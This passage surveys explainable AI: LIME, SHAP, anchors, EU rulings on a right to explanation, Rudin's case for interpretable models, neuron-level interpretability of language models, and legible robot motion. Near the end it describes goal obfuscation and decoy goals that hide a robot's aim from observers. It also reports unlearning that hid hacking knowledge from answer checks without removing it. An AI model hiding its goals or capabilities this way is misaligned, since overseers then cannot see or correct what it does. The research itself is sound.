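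Σ_z π(z) (p(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum is g's error over the copies z. The weight π shrinks as a copy's distance D from the real file grows, and σ controls how fast. Ω penalises complexity, and in the paper's examples it caps the number of terms in g. With 5,000 copies, explaining one output of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

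The paper's most persuasive example is a program that sorted newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right 94% of the time on messages it had not seen, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Nobody would have guessed this from the accuracy figure, and an engineer who saw the explanation would know what to fix.

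Someone has to choose σ. Wachter and colleagues compare the problem to a driver asking which way is north. Pointing is enough for a short trip, but on a longer one a road that starts out heading north may double back. They drew a curve on which a narrow neighbourhood and a wide one gave slopes in opposite directions. Depending on a setting she has never heard of, an applicant could be told either that more savings would help her or that they would hurt her.

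*Shapley values* come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to models under the name SHAP, with the fields of the file as the team. Field i receives

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of fields, S runs over every group of fields that leaves out i, and v(S) is the average score the model gives when only the fields in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the fields in S come before i.

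With two fields, the sum is easy to do by hand. Suppose the average score is 0.85. Knowing only the applicant's income brings it to 0.81, knowing only her debts brings it to 0.83, and knowing both brings it to 0.74. If income is counted first, it takes off 4 points and debt takes off another 7. If debt is counted first, it takes off 2 and income takes off another 9. Averaging the two orders gives 6.5 points for income and 4.5 for debt, which add up to the 11 points between 0.85 and 0.74.

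Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the score, a missing field must get no credit, and a field's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the field contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other fields are. LIME belongs to the same family but, with its usual settings, breaks the first or third condition. The proof is an advantage, but it applies only once someone has decided what it means for a field to be unknown. An exact calculation must also include every group of fields, and the number of groups doubles with each extra field, so programs estimate the values. They often treat fields as independent to do this, though income and debt seldom are.

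A more basic problem for a refused applicant is that Shapley values compare her with the average, while the bank compared her with a threshold. If the average had been 0.70, every field could have counted in her favour even though the bank refused her.

*Anchors* is a 2018 method by the same three researchers who devised LIME. An anchor is a set of conditions A that her file satisfies and for which

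P( z gets the same decision as x | z satisfies A ) ≥ r

Here z is a randomly altered copy of the file and r is a high threshold such as 0.95. The program builds up sets of conditions, tests each set on samples, and prefers the passing set that applies to the most files. An anchor describes the conditions that keep the refusal in place, whereas a counterfactual describes a change that would reverse it. She learns from the anchor that ten years at the same address would probably not have got her application approved. Of the four outputs, the anchor looks most like a rule, but it describes only what the model does and gives no reason for doing it.

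Two later questions for all four methods are whether their output is faithful to the model and whether it gives anyone grounds to reverse a decision.

### What European law gives her

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, with safeguards that include a right to contest the decision. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. The word "explanation" appears only in this recital, which is not binding.

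Wachter and colleagues concluded from this in 2017 that the GDPR contained no enforceable right to explanation. They read Article 15 as requiring only a general overview of the system, found no link between that information and the right to contest, and could cite regulators' guidance in support. Others disagreed, and *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* calls the question "a matter of some legal controversy". The question is hard to settle partly because, as Schmude and colleagues note, policy texts often do not specify whether an explanation should cover the whole system or one decision, or whether it should come before or after the decision.

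The Austrian customer with the €10 phone contract took the question to court. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which calls her CK, the data protection authority ordered the credit assessor to give her meaningful information, and the firm appealed, citing trade secrets. By then it had told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court held that this did not let her understand how the firm had arrived at her score. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, refused because it considered that the firm had already provided enough information. CK had some reason to doubt the firm's account, since her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

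A Vienna court asked an expert what the firm would have to hand over. The expert's list included the personal data the firm had used, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert added a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before CK's score and the six months after, so that she could check all this.

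The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view in February 2025, ruling that a formula alone was not enough and that CK needed an explanation that would let her understand the decision and challenge it. The Court suggested that one appropriate way to do this would be to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is very nearly the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed, although the ruling went against their reading of what the GDPR requires.

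The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Secret material goes to an authority or court instead, so the ruling in effect separates giving CK an account she can follow from checking that the account is true, which the expert had combined. Someone other than CK may have to do the checking. The Court interprets the law but doesn't decide the dispute, so the case then went back to Vienna, more than five years after CK had first won.

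The duty fell on Dun & Bradstreet, even though the phone company turned CK away, because of an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts that, under this ruling, a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with someone. If the bank in the loan example relies heavily on a score it buys from an agency, the applicant can take her questions to that agency.

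Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation that used a high-risk system, covering the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not *solely* automated, so a bank could not avoid it by having an officer sign each refusal. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

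It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The high-risk rules for credit scoring now start only on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 86 sits outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, so an applicant could argue that her right already applies. The bank could answer that the right depends on a classification whose rules are not yet in force. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, she would do better to rely on the GDPR and *Dun & Bradstreet*.

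### The double-standard objection

Several philosophers object that a right to explanation holds algorithms to a higher standard than people. Human loan officers also refuse applicants, and nobody can inspect their brains. An officer may give a reason that he thought of afterwards, or say only that the application was weak. As Huang and Grote summarise the objection, the right would require transparency well beyond current standards in service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice, and this double standard could lead to badly designed institutions. A bank might drop an accurate model and go back to officers who make more mistakes but face fewer questions. *No right to an explanation* concludes that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

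Vredenburgh replies that her argument applies to human decisions as well as algorithmic ones. In Kafka's *The Trial*, for example, human officials never tell the defendant, Josef K., the charge against him. Many human institutions already have to give reasons. British employers must give reasons for a dismissal on request, US agencies have to explain a proposed rule before they adopt it, and US creditors have to explain why they refuse credit. She would also hold people to this standard where they fall short of it. She adds that explaining an algorithm's decisions costs less than explaining a bureaucracy's, so the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict.

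The reply works well for the loan letter. A bank that must state its principal reasons when an officer refuses someone has little reason to object to stating them when a model does, and a counterfactual takes little computation. Cost still matters elsewhere. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) identify seven kinds of cost, including that of creating and storing logs of decisions, and argue that explanations are worth having only when their total benefits to society exceed their costs. Vredenburgh herself accepts a similar limit, since she exempts low-stakes decisions.

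The objection has more force against demands like the Vienna expert's, because no loan officer has ever had to produce a formula and a year of other customers' results. A decent answer is that the officer has no formula to produce, whereas the firm has one on file and applies it to everybody. A mistake in the formula will therefore recur in a way that one officer's lapse will not. This is a reason to let someone competent inspect the formula, but it doesn't give the applicant herself any particular claim to see it.

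## Interpretability: the case for models that people can understand directly

Giving a competent person the bank's formula helps only if that person can follow it, and even an expert usually cannot follow a large neural network. Advocates of interpretability conclude that for decisions as serious as credit or bail, institutions should use models that people can follow.

### Lipton's three senses

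Machine learning papers often call a model interpretable without defining the term, as Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He distinguishes between understanding the whole model, understanding its parts, and understanding how it learned.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, a mathematician can prove that training will converge to a single solution, even on data nobody has seen. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks.

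A simulatable model does not seem to be necessarily decomposable, although Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat these as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. If the bank's table had five lines labelled "factor A" to "factor E", a clerk could compute any score on paper without knowing what any line meant.

Lipton also denies that any family of models is inherently interpretable. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Even a readable weight can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the developer also included fields for old age, infancy and weak immunity, so the weight alone doesn't show whether vaccines raise or lower the risk.

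### Why Rudin would stop explaining black boxes

The best-known case for simple models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin first considers explanations that are themselves simpler models, meant to reproduce what the black box does. If the simpler model matched the black box on every application, the bank could use it to make lending decisions and discard the black box. If it doesn't, some explanations are wrong (one in ten at 90% agreement), and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

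Matching the outputs would not be enough either. In the criminal records Rudin has worked with, age and number of past offences are correlated with race. A model that used race could therefore closely imitate a black box that used only age and past offences, and its explanation would tell a defendant that the system expects his arrest because he is black. Rudin thinks the journalists who investigated COMPAS made this mistake when they fitted a linear formula containing race to its scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. (Their finding about unequal error rates doesn't rest on that formula.)

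The argument works well against a method such as LIME, which fits a stand-in for the model, but less well against counterfactuals. "With an income of $45,000 you would have got the loan" is a claim about one altered file, and the bank can confirm it by running that file through the model. The claim can be entirely true without making the model redundant. Rudin's separate objection to counterfactuals is that the smallest change may differ from person to person because of circumstances the database doesn't record.

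Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions the law should forbid a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would let institutions use black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Either rule would force firms to try interpretable methods. She doubts that many would do so without one, because a company that charges for each prediction cannot easily charge for a table that customers could copy onto a card.

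### A points score for the loan

Lenders already use something close to such a table. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. The inputs include debt ratio, late payments and the average age of accounts. Suppose the bank replaced its model with this invented score.

| Line | Points | The applicant |
|---|---|---|
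| Income of at least $45,000 | +1 | 0 |
| Debts of no more than 20% of income | +1 | 0 |
| No late payment in the past two years | +2 | +2 |
| Oldest account open for at least five years | +1 | +1 |
| A default on file | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | 2 |

A total of s points corresponds to a repayment probability of

1 / (1 + e^(1 − s))

which is 50% at one point, 73% at two and 88% at three. The bank's threshold is 80%, so she needs three points and has two.

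She can see every way to get the missing point. She could earn $45,000, cut her debts from $12,000 to $8,000, or show that the default belongs to a stranger with her name. The counterfactual letter about her income would still be true, but it might never mention the default, which is the only error in her file.

The table also shows what the bank does not count. It has no line for postcode, so postcode can affect the applicant's score only through fields that vary with it, such as income. A post-hoc explanation of her refusal cannot establish this, because a field that made no difference to her may still affect the next applicant. In Rudin's example of an omission that users can miss, COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

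Knowing what the score leaves out also helps an officer use facts from outside the file. If the applicant has signed a contract for a $46,000 job that starts next month, the officer can see that the job adds one point and brings her to 88%. An officer given only the number 0.74 would have to guess how much to adjust it for the new job.

A reader can also object to the rule itself. This table deducts two points for a single late phone bill but only one for a default. That may be reasonable, since people who default have usually paid late as well and so lose all three points, but a reader would need to see both lines together to think of questioning it.

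Short tables also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin points out that typing errors are common. If a clerk gets each entry wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error among 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For five entries, it is about 5%.

None of this shows that the points are right. Checking whether people who earn $45,000 repay more often than people who earn $44,000 requires repayment records.

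A program can choose the points from such records. The RiskSLIM algorithm, which Rudin describes, looks for whole numbers bⱼ between −10 and 10 that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ · (number of non-zero bⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is field j for past borrower i, and yᵢ is +1 if that borrower repaid and −1 if not. The first term penalises bad predictions. The second adds λ for every line in the table, so a line stays only if it reduces the first term by more than λ. With 20 candidate fields there are 21²⁰ possible tables, about 3 × 10²⁶, which is too many to try one by one. RiskSLIM rules out large groups at a time and, for a moderate number of fields, finds the best table or one close to it within minutes. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a medical score by hand.

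### Does simplicity cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that a five-line table must predict worse than a neural network, though many engineers believe it. Her example of this belief is a 2016 chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. The chart had no units on its axes and no data behind it.

Rudin's most relevant evidence on credit comes from a 2018 FICO contest that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Interpretable models did as well as the black boxes, and one that Rudin built with colleagues won a prize. That model adds up separate contributions from the inputs. In Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed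 in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models to find faults in the data and then fixing those faults.

She also offers a reason to expect such results. Let L(f) be the error of model f and f* the most accurate model anyone has found. The *Rashomon set* contains every model that is nearly as good:

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Past borrowers are limited in number, so a bank often cannot tell from its records which of many different models is best. With so many candidates, at least one is probably simple, though Rudin doesn't claim that this guarantees a simple model for any particular task. Models that are equally accurate overall can still give our applicant different results, so a bank that switches to a readable model may refuse different people even if it loses no accuracy.

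Rudin limits her strongest claim to structured data with meaningful fields, a description that fits a loan file much better than a photograph. For images, she cites a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical heads or feathers from its training examples. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. Lipton is more doubtful. He cites a medical task in which linear models could approach a neural network's accuracy only after engineers had reworked the inputs so heavily that they lost their plain meaning. He also warns that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match people at complex tasks.

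More recent evidence from text suggests that relying on the parts of a model people can understand can still reduce performance. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) identified individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, whose role in a language model they could describe, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The comparison slightly favours the classifiers, since the neurons needed no labels.

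No single curve of accuracy against simplicity could cover all interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which sorts models by Lipton's three senses, stresses that even models people call inherently interpretable differ greatly. It limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can work through them. That limit might reduce accuracy on a problem where a model with separately readable parts would lose none.

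### Opening a trained network

A bank can choose a points table, but a company that wants software to write computer code has no such option and will use a large neural network. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what computation a trained network performs by examining its internals, which post-hoc methods do not do. Unlike Rudin's approach, it is applied to models that were not built to be readable. It gives specialists with access to the model's internal numbers an understanding of some of its parts.

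Language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, h, and passes it through many layers. In part of each layer, neurons add to the list:

h → h + Σᵢ aᵢ(h) wᵢ

Neuron i computes an activation aᵢ, which measures how strongly it fires, and contributes aᵢ times a fixed list of numbers, wᵢ. A researcher can ask which texts make the neuron fire and how wᵢ affects the model's next word.

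For several years much of the field thought this would fail. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons are *polysemantic*, which means they respond to seemingly unrelated things. A famous example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that fired for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the neurons' activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. That brings back some of Rudin's worry, since they were now studying a stand-in for the network.

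### What researchers measured in 2026

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace how a model produces an output. The argument became public in October, when Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire said the field had misread its own evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both.

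Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In these audits, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many poles that seem to mix unrelated jobs developed from a single one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing.

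Another of Cammarata's results bears on the accuracy trade-off. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret. After the model was retrained at the same size and on the same data, but with modern improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep layers learn, not to make them readable.

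*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion, tested a different Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised groups of neurons raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description that just said "geography" would do well on a neuron that detects Colorado. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations word by word from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

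In November, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure measures something different from Cammarata's 90%. One neuron in the study pushes the model towards "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at what makes it fire would call it a mixture, but its output is a single name. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts usually depend on many neurons, though generally on ones that represent related concepts.

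*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The paper also reran the Goodfire test with the always-active neurons included and found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire's figure implies.

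These findings are compatible. In Lipton's terms, Cammarata, Tigges and Shone have good evidence that language models are more decomposable than people thought, but the Gemma count shows that they are still far from simulatable. An expert with a correct description of all 286,000 neurons could not work through one step of the model's reasoning by hand. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but no significant change to the big picture. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons are probably free of superposition but still expects something like it in the running list h.

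Specialists can also be misled. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) review reports that several standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random rather than learned. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, as statisticians do. Switching neurons off, as Tigges and Shone did, goes some way towards this, but Méloux and colleagues report that even causal tests of this general kind have produced misleading explanations like these.

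Partial understanding can be useful. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and studying the models' neurons helped show how. A developer who had checked only the models' answers could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### Krishnan's objection

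In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the demand for interpretability is badly framed because it treats one possible solution as the problem and draws attention away from others. She also argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical feature provides it. People usually want it for some other purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and they could often achieve that purpose without interpreting anything. For instance, a regulator can check whether the bank discriminates by comparing refusal rates for similar applicants, without examining the model.

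The objection that interpretability is vague is the easier one to answer. Rudin observes that accuracy also has different measures for different tasks, and nobody concludes that accuracy is a confused idea. Lipton recommends stating which sense of interpretability one means and then showing that the model has it.

Krishnan's point about ends is stronger. Lipton partly agrees. If trust in a model just means confidence that it performs well, he says, then accuracy tests are enough and interpretability adds nothing. But he thinks people ask for interpretability mainly when they cannot write down everything they want as a measurable goal. This matters for regulators because they can test only for the faults someone has thought of.

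His example is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the records, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given them less treatment, with possibly fatal results. Tests on more of the same records would have scored the model higher for this mistake, and nobody would have known to check asthma separately. A doctor reading a points table would have seen that it subtracted points for asthma and asked why.

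Krishnan's advice to state the purpose still makes sense for anyone drafting a rule. Article 13 of the AI Act says a bank must be able to "interpret" a system's output. Based on that wording alone, a software firm might offer the full points table or just a list of Shapley values.

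## Legibility in robotics: motion that reveals a goal

In robotics, legibility concerns what a person can work out from a robot's movement alone. A person working beside a robot arm can watch it, but she cannot stop to read its control software, however simple the software is. If the arm is reaching for one of two cups and she wants the other, she needs to know within a second or so which one it will pick up.

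### Inferring the goal and expecting the path

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the early part of the movement. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to handwriting. People write more clearly for others than in a diary, where a friend would expect to find their usual scrawl.

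Both properties depend on the observer's expectations, so Dragan and Srinivasa model the observer. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, and they represent efficiency by a cost C, such as the length of the path. Cheaper paths are exponentially more likely:

P(path) ∝ exp(−C(path))

The predictability score of a whole movement is exp(−C), which is highest for the cheapest path to the goal.

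To score legibility, they have to reason in the other direction, from the movement to the goal. Suppose the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | movement) ∝ P(movement | G) · P(G)

where P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was beforehand. The term P(movement | G) is the share of all paths from S to G, weighted by their probability, that begin with the observed movement. Adding up every path is impractical, so Dragan and Srinivasa let the cheapest path stand in for each set of paths. If V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, then

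P(movement | G) ≈ exp(−C(movement) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

The cost of the movement so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares goals. This leaves

P(G | movement) = P(G) exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) / Σ_H P(H) exp(V_H(S) − V_H(Q))

where H runs over all the goals she considers possible. The difference V_G(S) − V_G(Q) is the progress the hand has made towards G. A goal becomes more probable as the hand makes more progress towards it than towards the others.

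The legibility score averages the probability of the actual goal G* over the duration T of the movement, with more weight on the early part:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | movement up to t) (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

For an invented example, put two cups 40 cm in front of the hand, one 5 cm left of centre and the other 5 cm right. The hand is reaching for the right one, each centimetre of path costs one unit, and the observer starts out thinking both cups equally likely. One reach goes straight to the cup. The other first swings out to a point 10 cm forward and 6 cm to the right, then heads straight for the cup. The formula gives these probabilities for the right cup:

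| Distance forward | Straight reach | Bent reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cm | 60% | 87% |
| 20 cm | 77% | 93% |
| 30 cm | 96% | 99% |

After 10 cm, the hand on the straight reach is 30.2 cm from the right cup and 30.6 cm from the left, so the observer has very little evidence of which one it is heading for. On the bent reach, it is 30.0 cm from the right cup and 32.0 cm from the left. If the hand moves forward at a steady speed, weighting the four rows 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives rough legibility scores of 0.63 for the straight reach and 0.75 for the bent one. But the bent path is 1.4 cm longer, which cuts its predictability score to about a quarter of the straight path's. An observer who already knew the goal would therefore expect the straight reach, even though it would do little to help her infer the goal.

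Legibility and predictability don't always conflict. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) point out that they coincide when the efficient path to one goal would make no sense for any other, as when a robot in a corridor can head only for one end or the other. They also model inattention by dividing the costs by a number λ. With λ at 5, a distracted observer who has seen the first 10 cm of the bent reach gives the correct goal a probability of about 60%, no more than an attentive observer would after the same length of the straight reach.

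### Tests with human observers

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test the model. The participants watched videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. The researchers cropped out the human's head so that participants couldn't follow the gaze.

Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, with path type accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores. The paths themselves also differed little by the formula, which gave HERB's legible reach a legibility score of 0.67 and its predictable reach 0.63.

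Other participants learned the goal first, drew the path they expected, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. On average they rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher, again a small effect. The paper reports this result for the dot and the human, but the printed p-value for the human, 0.28, would not be significant and may be a misprint.

The result did not hold for HERB, as people found its legible reach at least as predictable as its straight one. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five more people with no technical background how they thought HERB would reach, and got five different answers. One thought a straight reach would knock over the other object because HERB's hand was so big. Another thought it would move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The model needs a cost function that matches the observer's expectations, but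 these five people expected different motions. A robot that is legible to its designers may therefore be hard for a newcomer to read.

The formula also puts no limit on exaggeration. In the two-object case, with the cost function the researchers used, a computer that maximises the legibility score keeps bending the path further from the other object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the path's cost at β and tested seven versions of the dot's reach on 320 more participants. Legibility rose until β reached 40. They had expected it to fall at higher values, but it did not fall significantly, apparently because people who saw the most exaggerated paths either guessed at once or waited until the end.

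In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of the reach. They were more confident and more often right about the goal at β = 40 than with either the straight reach or the most exaggerated one, at β = 320. At 320 they were also more inclined to think that the robot was going for neither object. The formula cannot represent that belief, because it divides all the probability among the listed goals.

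### Working alongside a robot

Working with a robot is harder than watching one on video, and the best evidence that legibility helps with real work comes from *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one to fetch the matching ingredients. Teams worked more fluently when the motion was legible than when it was predictable. Participants also came to see the legible motion as what they would have expected, but this effect disappeared in a follow-up task that did not require them to infer the goal.

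Both kinds of motion did better than paths from a standard planner that only avoids collisions. Some participants thought the planner's paths were attempts to deceive them. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible of several such paths.

Legibility helps only if the robot reveals something the observer needs to know. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while a robot came the other way. In one version, the robot's motion made its destination clear, but this was of little use to pedestrians who wanted to know on which side it would pass. The robot and pedestrian got on course for a comfortable pass only 0.08 seconds before they were closest, compared with 0.28 seconds when the robot's motion was not designed to be legible. When the robot signalled its passing side, they were on course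 between 1.16 and 1.63 seconds before they were closest.

Two of the three passing-side versions also adapted to the walker, so they differed from the destination version in more than signalling. But the third chose its side at random and still resolved encounters much earlier than the destination version. Participants' ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between versions. In a second experiment, 45 people did a listening test on a phone as they walked. The legible versions still benefited their movement, but participants did not rate those versions any better.

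### Legible, predictable and explicable plans

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish three ways a plan can be easy to read, using the example of a robot that only moves around a grid and cannot go backwards.

A *legible* plan helps an observer narrow down the robot's goal. On a grid with three possible goals, for example, a legible plan starts with a move that makes it clear which one the robot is heading for, while an ambiguous plan starts with moves that would suit all three.

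An *explicable* plan is close to what the observer expects for a known goal. In the example, the robot goes straight to the goal. A longer route might be better because the robot's arm sticks out and could hit a wall, but an observer who doesn't know about the arm would see a pointless detour.

When the goal is known, a *predictable* plan reduces the number of ways the robot might finish. Several routes may be equally short, and so all explicable, but only one may have a first move that determines the rest. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa had earlier used "predictable" to mean something closer to what Chakraborti and colleagues call explicable. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) keep the older definitions and note that a robot with an obvious goal can still surprise people by jerking or suddenly changing its route.

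Legibility, predictability and explicability don't guarantee that the observer has found the robot's true goal. Chakraborti and colleagues say that the set of goals the observer considers "may not contain the real goal of the agent". Legibility requires only some correspondence between the real goal and one in that set. A robot can also follow a predictable or explicable plan to the goal the observer expects while doing something else as well.

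In the cup example, suppose the hand is actually going to press a switch just behind the cup on the right. The observer considers only the two cups, so after 30 cm of the bent reach she is still 99% sure that the hand will pick up the cup on the right. The loan applicant could make the same mistake. The bank's form appears to be for checking her income, and it may be, but the bank might also be collecting the figures to sell her insurance.

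A designer can also use the same mathematics to hide a goal. Chakraborti and colleagues describe goal obfuscation as the inverse of legibility, in which the planner keeps as many goals plausible as possible. A planner can also make a decoy look more likely than the real goal. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a single setting that runs from −1, for the most ambiguous path, to 1, for the most legible. They have tested it only in simulation, without human observers. Someone who watches such a robot sees its path but not the setting, so her confidence about the goal is weak evidence that the designer meant her to know it.

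### Correcting a robot that is about to fail

If an observer can tell early where a robot is going, she should be able to stop it before it makes a mistake. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, a study of robots that guess which object a person wants and help her steer toward it. In a simulation with two objects close together, they paused the task halfway and asked 20 participants which object the robot had inferred. Participants answered correctly 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, barely better than chance, and 96% to 99% of the time with legible assistance.

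In a test with 15 participants on a real robot arm, legible assistance reduced steering effort by 27%, but the task took 12% longer. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong, and they warn that legible motion could then make the error harder to ignore. That might prompt the person to correct it, or it might just make the robot harder to override.

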